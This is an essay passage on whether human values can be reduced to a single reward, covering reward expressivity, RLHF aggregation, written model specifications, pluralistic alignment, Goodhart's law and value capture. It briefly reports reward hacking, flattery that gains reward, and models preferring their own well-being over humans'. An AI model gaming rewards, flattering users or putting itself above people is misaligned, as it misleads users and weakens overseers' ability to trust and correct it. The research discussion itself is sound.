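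Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted sums miss some reasonable choices. Suppose a driverless taxi has three routes. The first scores 10 for comfort and 0 for punctuality, the second 4 for each, and the third 0 for comfort and 10 for punctuality. A passenger who wants a tolerable journey in both respects would take the second, but a weighted sum would never select it. With any weights that add up to 1, the second route scores 4, and either the first or the third scores at least 5.

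A defender of single numbers can score each route by the lower of its two marks, which gives 4 to the second route and 0 to the others. This works for whole journeys, but the score can't be awarded step by step. If the first half of a journey scores 10 and 0 and the second half scores 0 and 10, the lower mark is 0 in each half but 10 for the whole journey. The difficulty is therefore in adding up rewards over time, not in using a number to rank the journeys.

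Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals pursue food, water, company and relief from pain, and they must respond to pain at once but can go hungry for days. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), though critical of the reward hypothesis, concedes that having several drives doesn't refute it. A fixed function could combine the drives into one number, and any weights that change with context could be included in the description of the situation. There is still a practical argument for keeping the objectives separate, since an agent that has learned about each one can adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change, while an agent that has seen only the total has to learn again.

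### A task that no reward expresses

Designers normally use Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's current situation and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some simple tasks cannot be expressed as a Markov reward. In one of their cases, the agent has two actions and must take a different one in each of two situations.

Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen and then a hall, and its owner wants it to mop one room and vacuum the other, in either order. The designer sets a reward of 3 for mopping the kitchen, 1 for vacuuming it, 2 for mopping the hall and 4 for vacuuming it.

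| Kitchen | Hall | Acceptable | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mop | Vacuum | Yes | 7 |
| Vacuum | Mop | Yes | 3 |
| Mop | Mop | No | 5 |
| Vacuum | Vacuum | No | 5 |

The totals for the two acceptable plans add up to 10, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. The two sums are equal whatever the rewards are, because each pair of plans uses all four rewards once. The acceptable plans therefore can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks the hall's rewards equally in both sums.

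A designer can reward a robot for changing tools by including the tool it used last in the description of its present situation. Promises can be handled in the same way. Whether it is right to give a flat to one family may depend on what an officer promised another family last year. A designer can include that promise in the description too, but only after realising that promises matter.

Tasks that no reward can express aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. They also found an efficient procedure that either produces a reward for a given task or shows that none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where a robot will work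 may therefore be unable to write its goal as a reward, even if the goal is the same everywhere.

### What the hypothesis assumes

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which goals rewards can express. It treats a goal as a ranking of gambles over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. If the ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, each history has a utility, and the designer can set the reward at every step to the change in utility. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but calculating them requires a record of everything that has happened so far.

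For a Markov reward, the ranking must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Each possible first step must multiply the difference in value between any two continuations by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. A step may therefore make later choices matter less, but it can't reverse their order. The cleaning task breaks this rule because vacuuming the hall is the better next step after mopping the kitchen, but mopping the kitchen is better after vacuuming it. Bowling and colleagues proved that the hypothesis, as they interpret it, holds for exactly those goals that satisfy all five axioms, and they published a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

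One of Abel and colleagues' cases fails for a different reason, because it concerns what an agent would do in a situation it never reaches. Someone hiring a guard might care whether the guard would take a bribe, even if nobody ever offers one. Bowling and colleagues assume that two ways of behaving are equally good if they produce the same histories, so their framework cannot express this preference.

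Limits on behaviour can also break the axioms. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average delay to 10 minutes or less. Policy A earns £20 a trip with a 10-minute delay, B earns £40 with a 15-minute delay, and C earns £10 with a 5-minute delay. The firm prefers A to B, because B exceeds the limit. An even chance of A or C earns £15 on average with an average delay of 7.5 minutes, while an even chance of B or C earns £25 with an average delay of 10. Both are within the limit, so the firm prefers the second. This reversal violates independence. Many safety rules have the same form as the firm's limit, so a designer who writes one as a fixed penalty in the reward may get a different policy from the one intended.

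The reward hypothesis assumes completeness, meaning that any two outcomes can be ranked or tied. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis cannot give an agent goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. A designer who finds justice and mercy incommensurable in some case must favor one or call it a tie before writing the reward.

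*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives conditions for deciding whether a Markov reward can express goals that involve several objectives, attitudes to risk, or what an agent could do as well as what it does. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares eleven ways of specifying goals and finds eight of them more expressive than Markov rewards, including strict priorities, limits, and formulas about the order of events. Markov rewards remain popular partly because they suit dynamic programming, a method that builds long plans efficiently from the solutions to shorter ones. For goals that require only a good enough result, Abel and Ho list the computational benefits as unknown.

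Abel and Ho also say that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. On their account, its meaning is the ranking of behaviours that it helps to produce, so two reward functions that produce the same ranking have the same meaning. This is same-verdict translation, and *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows that it can require very little. If a goal is simply to follow one fixed policy, the designer can assign a reward of +1 to whatever action the policy prescribes and −1 to anything else, so the reward contains only what the designer had already decided.

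### Learning a score from choices

Nobody can write a policy in advance for every question a chatbot might get, so developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same request and pick one. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model that gives every possible answer a score, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

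The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 60 per cent of raters prefer response A to response B, the best gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At 75 per cent it is about 1.10. Only the gaps matter, so adding the same amount to every score for a request changes nothing.

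Suppose someone asks a chatbot for its opinion of the council's sale of the site. Answer A calls the sale a betrayal and answer B calls it a reasonable trade-off. All the raters might find A slightly better and each pick it six times out of ten, or 60 per cent might be certain that the sale was a betrayal and 40 per cent certain that it wasn't. The gap between the two answers' reward scores is 0.41 in both cases. A chatbot that told people the matter was close would describe the first group fairly well but the second badly, since hardly anyone in the second group thinks it is close.

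The scores also don't reflect how much is at stake for each rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a minority of low-income students who badly need information about Pell Grants, a form of US financial aid for such students. If eight students slightly prefer an answer about something else and two need the one about grants, the first answer scores higher, even if the two lose far more than the eight gain.

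Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters differ in ways the model has no data on, this kind of training ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting system. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B wins, even though 60 raters prefer A to B. If every pair of answers comes up equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores also put B first, and predict that only about 42 per cent of raters will pick A over B. Without C, A would have come first. A developer who picks a training formula, even for convenience, is therefore also picking a voting system. For this reason *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes every such training objective as a rule for collective decisions.

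Sometimes no set of scores fits the raters' preferences. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three answers where two-thirds of raters prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Fitting each preference requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps would add up to about 2.08. But they must add up to 0, because the cycle ends at the score where it began.

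Dong and colleagues show that a reward model that represents the answers in more detail reduces one kind of error but can increase another. A crude model that can't distinguish the first answer from the third has to score them equally, which is wrong but hides the cycle. A more detailed model can distinguish them, and then has to fit preferences that no scores can fit. In experiments on synthetic data and three sets of real preferences, the total error was often lowest for a model of intermediate detail. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the choices without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

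*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that a single score gives an agent one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator is, and leaves every other aspect of quality uncontrolled. This seems too strong. A student who gets one mark per essay can still learn over many essays that both spelling and argument affect it. But the student can't learn from the marks that the teacher would never let one make up for the other, because a single mark does let that happen.

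### Written specifications

AI companies have also described in ordinary language how they want their systems to behave. Anthropic's constitution sets out how its model Claude should act and why. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI also removed much of the older guidance on style.

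Unlike a reward function, these documents can use words such as "honest" and "betray" without defining them in neutral terms. Abel and colleagues had already suspected that a task described in natural language might not be expressible as a reward. The important question is therefore how the document affects the system.

In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model reads a written principle and two answers, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The developers fit scores to many such choices, much as they would with human raters, and train the system to increase its score. The judging model can take account of everything written in the principle, but only its choice is used to fit the scores. If it rejects one answer for being deceptive and another for rambling, the two rejections look the same in the data. The system may still learn the difference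 from the pattern of rejections over thousands of cases, but it has to infer reasons that were written in the principles.

Written principles also have to be weighed against each other. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) says that an instruction to be helpful and harmless states a conflict without resolving it. OpenAI resolves part of the conflict by making faithfulness to human intent the foundation and setting firm boundaries that instructions can't override. Within those boundaries, the model has to use judgment to resolve the rest.

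Developers can also train a system on the reasons themselves. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not on separate audits.

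Training an AI system on documents minimises a number that typically measures how badly the system predicts the next word. That number measures how well the system has learned a text, not how good an action is, and the text can contain reasons, exceptions and words like "betrayed". A system can therefore be trained on a single-number objective without anyone having translated values into a scale.

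The results also bear on same-meaning translation, which requires someone to apply a judgment correctly to new cases. The models trained on examples resembling the test learned verdicts that didn't carry over to the audits, while a model trained to give advice behaved better in situations unlike its training. This is evidence that reasons help a system generalise. It doesn't show that the system acts for those reasons, and later training on scores could weaken what the system learned from the reasons.

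### Whether values fit the methods

Much of the recent argument is about the theory of value behind these methods. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and recorded what each assumed. At least two people annotated every paper, and the last column shows how often annotators agreed.

| What the papers did | Share of papers | Agreement |
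|---|---|---|
| Treated values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% |
| Used utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% |
| Used preferences in place of values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Neither defined nor described values | 79% | 75.1% |
| Described values thinly, without social context | 66% | 52.8% |
| Treated values as static | 53% | 51.0% |

91 per cent of the papers didn't say which group's values a system should follow, and only 29 of the 94 gave the number of raters. Annotators often disagreed about thin and static values, so the figures for those two categories are not very reliable. They disagreed just as often about whether a paper assumed one basic value or several.

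The way the sample was collected also makes some of these results more likely. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, most of them about learning from human feedback, and collected papers published up to 2024 that cited them. Researchers who cite work on preference learning are likely to use preferences. Contrary to what Smart and colleagues say, a paper can also use utility maximisation to train a system without assuming that there is only one value, because a pluralist's ranking can have a utility function too. But the finding that about four in five papers on aligning AI with human values never say what values are doesn't depend on this point.

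Smart and colleagues build on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), in which Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the preferentist approach. This approach assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that aligning AI with preference data is a sound way to make it safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. A good housing officer doesn't just do whatever most applicants would prefer, and an AI system in that job would need to take account of what officers owe to applicants. Somebody must still check whether a system meets the standards, and if that check gives every answer a mark, it again reduces the judgment to a score.

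Spizzirri argues that any fixed statement of values will fail as AI systems become more capable. The argument combines three older problems:

- Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. A rater may pick an answer from conviction, on a whim or by mistake.
- Values such as liberty and mercy have no common measure, so no utility function represents them completely.
- AI systems change the world in which people wrote the statement. A system trained to get users' consent may become so trusted that they agree to things they would once have refused, and "consent" then no longer settles what the system may do.

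Spizzirri says that keeping several objectives separate leads to another problem. The system must still pick one option when it acts, and it can do so only by applying hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person every time.

The second step relies on a view of values that Dorr and colleagues, among others, reject. Even if that view is right, Spizzirri's list of ways to choose omits one that Williams defended, which is to judge the particular case on its reasons without any general weights. If that is impossible, people can't do it either, so the trap is not an objection specific to AI. The third problem is harder to answer, but Spizzirri says it arises only when a statement of values stops changing in response to the world it governs, and he accepts that fixed statements are often adequate for limited tools under supervision. Companies do revise their documents, but it is an open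 question whether they can revise them, and retrain their systems, as fast as those systems change what the words mean.

Other researchers have found that AI systems behave as if they had utility functions. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to the answers. Larger models had fewer cycles in their preferences, and their choices between lotteries fit expected utility theory more closely. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity with simple statistical tools, which suggests that the utilities are more than a summary of the answers.

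This is evidence that one scale can describe a system's preferences, even if nobody wrote the scale down. But people would not endorse all of those preferences. In some contexts the models valued their own well-being above that of humans, and they valued human lives differently depending on the country. Smart and colleagues add that developers train these systems with methods based on utility theory, so it may not be surprising that the results fit the theory. Coherent choices by a language model are therefore weak evidence that human values can be put on a single scale.

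The coherence may also depend on the kind of question. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested how nine models acted in three scripted situations. In one, a support agent had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. The study ran five versions of each situation, which differed only in wording, 100 times each at every level of stakes. For eight of the nine models, rewording changed how often the model took the action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one case, and the largest change was 99 points.

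Three situations is a small sample, and stronger models have come out since then. The models' answers were also far from random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96 per cent of the time at the lowest price and 2 per cent at the highest. But a utility function fitted to a model's average answers may poorly predict what the model will do when a customer phrases a request differently.

### Keeping several scores

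Some researchers would keep several scores instead of one. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores a system separately on several dimensions, then combines the scores using weights that depend on the request. This can protect against tricks that raise only one score. Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a flattering answer gains 2 points on the first dimension but loses 1.5 on each of the others. Its total falls by 0.1 (0.8 − 0.9), so flattery isn't rewarded. If it lost only 1 point on each, its total would rise by 0.2 and flattery would be rewarded. A single reward built from the same weighted sum would give the same results, but separate scores let people see what drives the total and change the weights.

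Developers who don't want to combine the scores can use a set of utility functions, as Dubra and colleagues do, and reject only the options that are worse by every function. They must still choose among the remaining options. Vamplew and colleagues would have the system learn a good policy for each of many possible weightings, so that a user can choose later. This takes more computation and loses some mathematical guarantees. When each agent in a finite game maximises one number, there is always a set of strategies, possibly involving chance, from which no agent gains by departing alone, but there may be no such set when each agent has several numbers to maximise.

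Pluralistic alignment is another approach, meant to respect disagreement between people. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions in 2024. A system could present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever outlook a user asks for, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. Sixty per cent call the sale a betrayal and 40 per cent don't, and none of the three versions reduces that split to a gap of 0.41. They work better for answering questions than for acting. An AI agent that has to either sign the contract for the site or refuse can't present a range of views. If it copied the population, it would refuse 60 per cent of the time and sign 40 per cent, and Libert and colleagues count near-even splits like that as a defect.

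If an AI system adopts an outlook on request, someone must still decide whose requests count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that this is a question of governance. A system can do exactly what its developer and its user want and still harm other people, such as tenants who never use it. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, suggest giving the different sides their own AI agents, which would reason about one another's values and negotiate. Tzeng and Dignum admit that naming a person's values doesn't settle what that person would accept. In their example, two residents appeal to the good of the community, but one defends a factory because it provides jobs and the other wants it closed because it pollutes. An agent given only how highly each resident ranked the community's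 good couldn't determine which side to argue for.

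## Mistaking the model's terms for the world

The residents disagree about the factory, and the rankings omit their reasons for wanting it open or closed. Anyone who remembers this can ask them, but people who work with the numbers every day sometimes forget and treat the numbers as a full account of what is at stake.

### Misplaced concreteness

In *Science and the Modern World*, the philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead (1925) named this error the "Fallacy of Misplaced Concreteness", which he described as "mistaking the abstract for the concrete". His main example was seventeenth-century physics, which described nature as bits of matter, each in a definite place at a definite moment. This description worked superbly for calculating how planets move. Philosophers then took it as a complete description of nature, and had to conclude that roses have no scent of their own and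 the sun no radiance. Whitehead found that unbelievable, and thought people reached this conclusion only because they had forgotten how much the physicists had left out.

Whitehead accepted that abstraction is necessary. "You cannot think without abstractions," he wrote, and people who keep to a few clear ideas can deduce a great deal from them. But they may stop paying attention to everything else. Whitehead thought this had happened with the political economy of the early nineteenth century. It destroyed many fallacies and taught people how to think about the industrial revolution, but those who thought only in its terms came to see workers as "mere hands". *A.N. Whitehead's Fallacy of Misplaced Concreteness* reports that the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen later called the fallacy the cardinal sin of standard economics.

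So the users of a language make this error when they forget or deny that it leaves things out. The omission alone is not the error, and perhaps every value language has some.

Misplaced concreteness is easy to confuse with two other problems. Suppose the council reports how many of the forty households it has rehoused. If a clerk counts two families twice, the figure is wrong, and a recount will fix it. If the council pays a bonus for each household rehoused, officers may put families in a hotel for a night and record them as rehoused. The figure then rises while nobody's housing improves. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. The officers needn't be confused, since they know a hotel room isn't a home.

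Suppose the count is accurate and nobody manipulates it. The council has moved all forty households across town, and a councillor concludes that the tenants have nothing left to complain about. The councillor's mistake is misplaced concreteness, and neither a recount nor an end to the bonuses would correct it. A developer makes the same mistake by assuming that a reward model's score captures everything the raters meant by a good answer.

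### When objections have to fit the form

A large institution can manage only what its offices can record, compare and add up. The political scientist James C. Scott called such things legible in his 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen illustrates the idea in *Value Capture* (2024) with an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. An acre is the same size everywhere, but only people who knew the local soil, weather and game could say how big a hide was, which made it useless to a distant office.

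Suppose a king rewards each soldier with ten acres, and one soldier's land turns out to be desert. If he complains, a clerk can check the register and correctly reply that he got ten acres like everybody else. The soldier could have shown that he got much less than the others if the land had been measured in hides, a unit based on how much land it takes to support a household, but the register records only acres.

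Glen Weyl thinks experts often treat the public as the clerk treats the soldier. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), he defines technocracy as leaving most policy to experts trained in formal methods. He points out that these experts talk to one another in papers, seminars and conversations, but want the public's views as votes, survey answers, "likes" or purchases, which they evidently consider inadequate for their own discussions.

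One of his cases is school choice. In some districts, families rank the schools they want and an algorithm assigns the places. Weyl objects that the designers apply principles of justice meant for a whole society to one district's school places. A parent can rank the schools on the form but can't use it to say that the district should desegregate them or raise taxes to improve the worst ones. The parent can still say so at a public meeting, but the danger is that officials will answer that the algorithm treated every family's ranking fairly.

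Weyl notes that every student of city planning now reads Jane Jacobs, but experts usually learn such lessons after the damage, and the next formal system has different gaps. He therefore wants designers to give up some efficiency for systems that outsiders can understand and criticise in ordinary language. He makes the same demand of AI. He argues that if designers can't state everything that matters in their own formal terms, they can't make a powerful AI system safe just by giving it the right goal, and that the people it affects need to be able to see what it is doing and restrain it.

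### When institutions change to fit the measure

U.S. News & World Report ranks American law schools using a formula that has relied heavily on new students' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment rate. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the effects in *Engines of Anxiety*, which Nguyen summarises. Before the rankings, some schools concentrated on legal research, some on corporate law and some on serving poor communities nearby. Applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Once the rankings appeared, schools that spent money on things outside the formula dropped down the list and lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave up their distinctive missions.

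Sauder and Espeland interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members for an article on law school rankings. ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* reports that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their position, and many spent heavily in a kind of arms race. This is partly an example of Goodhart's law. A dean can think the ranking is nonsense and still try to raise the school's position to keep its donors.

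But when institutions change in this way, misplaced concreteness becomes harder to notice. A ranking that ignores service to poor communities leaves out a lot when many schools provide it. Once most of them have stopped, the ranking leaves out much less, and someone who compares it with the schools will find it quite accurate. The ranking can also create some of the differences it measures. A school that falls in the ranking attracts applicants with lower scores, and the formula then counts those scores against it.

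Law schools have found it hard to leave the U.S. News rankings. Yale and Harvard withdrew in November 2022, and Harvard's dean said it had become "impossible to reconcile" the school's principles with the rankings' methods and incentives. U.S. News replied, according to Fortune (2022), that students needed the information and that somebody had to hold law schools accountable. That is reasonable, since an applicant with no lawyers in the family may have few other ways to compare schools. The magazine kept ranking the schools that had withdrawn. TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) lists Yale as tied for first in each of the next three editions, while Harvard moved from fifth to fourth to sixth.

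U.S. News also changed its formula in response to the boycott, and schools' positions have fluctuated since. In 2026 Georgetown fell to 18th, from 14th a year earlier. When Berkeley's position changed, its dean told reporters that this was because of the formula, and that the school was the same, according to The American Bazaar. An applicant who equated rank with quality would have concluded that Berkeley itself had changed a good deal in a year.

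### When people take the measure as their goal

Deans chase rankings because they have to. Many applicants, Espeland and Sauder found, seemed to care about rank for its own sake, and assumed that the point of applying was to get into the "best" school on the list. Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when three conditions hold:

- A person or group has values that are rich and subtle, or is still working them out.
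- An institution or a technology offers a simplified version of those values, usually as a number.
- The simplified version, exactly as given, comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

Nguyen's relative went on holiday in Europe with two friends, John and Shelley, who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. John and Shelley refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily step target. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. They had an exact figure for steps but nothing similar for art or friendship.

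Capture doesn't require rewards. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The UN published it with a long report explaining how much the index oversimplified. Governments mostly ignored the report and worked hard to climb the ranking, although no money or power depended on it.

A person can use a simple target without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy might aim for a number of steps each day, check after a few months whether it has helped, and drop the target if it hasn't. Nguyen contrasts this with what he calls application capture. An academic may sincerely say they care about truth and understanding, but judge each of their articles by its citation count. They would deny that citations are the same as understanding, so they don't hold the false belief that Whitehead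 described, but they act much as if they did.

Nguyen's *The Score* (2026) opens with his own case. According to 99% Invisible, nobody told him to care about philosophy's rankings, but everyone around him talked in those terms, and he came to assume that success meant climbing them. His work bored him so much that he nearly left the profession, and he recovered by following his curiosity instead. The book also distinguishes an activity's goal from its purpose, in a passage quoted in Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026). The goal of fly-fishing is to catch fish, but pursuing it teaches a person to watch the river and notice that the first mayflies hatch at about the time the hummingbirds arrive. That kind of attention is closer to the purpose. An angler who catches nothing might still have an excellent day, but emptying the river with a net would defeat the purpose.

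Nguyen argues that ready-made values harm people because they fit badly. When he tried to climb harder and harder rock faces, as most beginners do, he was miserable. He changed his aim to climbing gracefully and began to enjoy it. A person who adopts an institution's measure unaltered can't make such adjustments, because the institution needs the measure to be the same for everyone.

This is plausible, but it rests mainly on examples and a theory of how people learn what suits them. Some people are also surely better off captured. A man who never exercised before he bought a Fitbit may gain years of life from his obsession. Nguyen accepts that the benefits sometimes outweigh the harms, and thinks large groups often need one precise target, to cut carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates, for instance. He helped set such targets when his university's humanities departments campaigned for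 more posts and a more diverse faculty. He would also have liked to ask for more creative work, but nobody could think of a way to track it.

### Defending friendship as a means

Effective altruists face a demanding version of this problem because they may adopt the total good they do as their measure. In Clearer Thinking's *Critiquing Effective Altruism* (2022), the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, discussed it with Michael Nielsen and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Greenberg quoted a man who had once mentally converted the price of every dinner into a fraction of a life he could have saved. Greenberg also said he had heard effective altruists defend friendship on the grounds that it would make them more effective, and he wondered whether they were rationalising.

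Cotra thought they were, though she saw some truth in the argument, since happy people usually get more done. She found it clearer to say, "I have a lot of values," and helping everyone impartially was one of them. She used to sort her motives into altruism and selfishness. Calling her parents or helping a depressed friend wasn't impartial, so she had to count it as selfish, even when it was no fun. She came to resent this. Her two categories left no room for loyalty or affection, and for a time she mistook this flaw in the categories for a fact about herself.

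Restating the value of friendship in terms of productivity still leads to the usual verdict that people should keep their friends. But the same reasoning implies that they should drop a friend who becomes ill and takes up too many working hours. Most people would consider that monstrous, which suggests that productivity is not their reason for having friends.

Even after Cotra admitted to having several values, part of her still felt that wanting friends for their own sake was a moral failing. She thought her utilitarian side had an advantage because it was the easiest to put into words and because it always wanted more. She also wanted to be a good daughter, but that had never meant wanting to maximise her parents' approval. If she is right, the value a person can state most precisely may prevail for reasons unrelated to its importance, much as the step count did with John and Shelley.

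Nielsen doubted that calculation would find the most valuable projects either. A funder in the 1660s could not have estimated the benefits of Isaac Newton's work, because nobody had the concepts to describe them. Cotra agreed that few of history's most important discoveries came from calculating expected benefits. But she pointed out that Nielsen was judging Newton by how much good he did, which is the effective altruists' own standard. His examples might therefore show them how to pursue their goal better without giving them a reason to abandon it.

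### Why anyone would want a mechanism

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Weyl in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*. He complained that critics of technocracy always tell the same few stories of failure, such as Soviet collective farms and the planned city of Brasília. He argued that, by the same loose standard, compulsory vaccination and the court-ordered desegregation of American schools were technocratic too, since experts imposed both on people who protested. He also noted that James Scott and Weyl use "legibility" in opposite senses. James Scott worries about governments making people's lives legible to officials, while Weyl wants officials' plans to be legible to the people.

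Alexander mainly argues that formal rules are valuable because they restrict judgment. He compares them to the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast. Officials who draw electoral districts by judgment tend to produce bizarre shapes that favour their own party, whereas a program that divides a state into compact blocks leaves little room for bias. American universities adopted "holistic" admissions in the 1920s to keep out Jewish applicants whom an exam would have let in. An exam can also be biased, but everyone can inspect its weights, while a biased admissions officer may reject people one at a time without anybody noticing.

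He also defended effective altruists' use of numbers, which he described as a guide to further thought. Weyl's essay, published a few months before Covid-19, had listed biological catastrophes among the extremely unlikely risks that worried the movement. Open Philanthropy had spent almost $50 million on preparing for pandemics and similar threats, partly because even rough estimates suggested the danger was very large.

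In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he knew less than he should about the communities he had criticised. But he said that he was not against mechanisms, since he designs them for a living, and that the essay was partly a criticism of himself. He rejected some of the counterexamples, saying that desegregation, for example, followed decades of campaigning by the communities concerned. He objects to people calling their own method a mechanism and treating it as uniquely unbiased, so that they never have to justify it in terms that people who think differently would accept.

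Alexander and Weyl disagree less than their titles suggest. Alexander is right that a published rule exposes bias that private judgment hides, and Weyl doesn't dispute this in his reply. Weyl is also right that checking whether officials followed a rule is different from asking whether the rule measures the right thing. An election, one of Alexander's examples, allows both kinds of scrutiny because the count, as in quadratic voting, doesn't limit the reasons people may give.

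Weyl's remedy carries a risk that Nguyen has discussed in work on transparency. Experts who must justify themselves to outsiders may start to act only on reasons that outsiders can easily check. A philosophy department that has to prove its worth to the public is likely to cite graduates' salaries, and may come to care about them more than it should.

### Formulas against experts

The best evidence for formal methods comes from studies that compare experts with formulas on the same task. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies of human health and behaviour. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent, with little difference in the rest. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas.

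The formulas can be very simple. In the 1960s Lewis Goldberg tested a rule that tells psychosis from neurosis by adding three scores from a personality questionnaire and subtracting two others. On 861 patients the rule was right about 70 per cent of the time. The 29 judges who saw the same scores averaged 62 per cent, and the best reached 67. Alexander adds that doctors who see an algorithm's answer and may overrule it usually do worse than the algorithm alone, even after being warned of this.

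This counts against the view that the remedy for misplaced concreteness is to let people adjust the numbers by judgment. If the council wants to predict which tenants will fall behind with the rent, it should probably use a formula and tell its officers not to adjust the result.

But all these studies can count errors only against an outcome that both sides accept as the right answer. A rent record shows whether tenants fell behind, but no record or later event shows in the same way whether the council betrayed them. A formula fitted to people's verdicts on betrayal could at best predict those verdicts. Goldberg's study was mildly limited in this way, because its right answers were the hospitals' own diagnoses. The evidence therefore supports using formulas to predict agreed outcomes, including the many predictions on which moral arguments depend, but it has no bearing on which outcomes people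 should care about.

### Signs of the error

A person using a model can't easily notice what it has taught them to ignore. The cases suggest some things to look for:

- The number changes and nobody can point to a change in what it measures, as with Berkeley's rank.
- Officials restate an objection in the model's terms before they answer it, as some did when they took the Yavapai's refusal to sell for haggling.
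- Everyone has access to the warnings about a measure and nobody acts on them, as happened with the Human Development Index.
- People explain a choice by a benefit whose disappearance wouldn't change their minds. Someone who says they have friends in order to work better can ask whether they would drop a friend who slowed them down.
- Nobody can say what result would make them change the measure or give it up. A walker who keeps up a step count through worsening knee pain has probably stopped asking.

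Refusing to make an exception does not necessarily mean that someone has mistaken the model's terms for the world. A doctor who follows the formula despite a strong hunch, or an admissions office that won't bend its rule for a donor's child, may understand well what the number leaves out, and may have decided in advance not to trust their own judgment in the moment. To find out, one would have to ask when they last reviewed the rule and whether anyone it had failed took part in the review.
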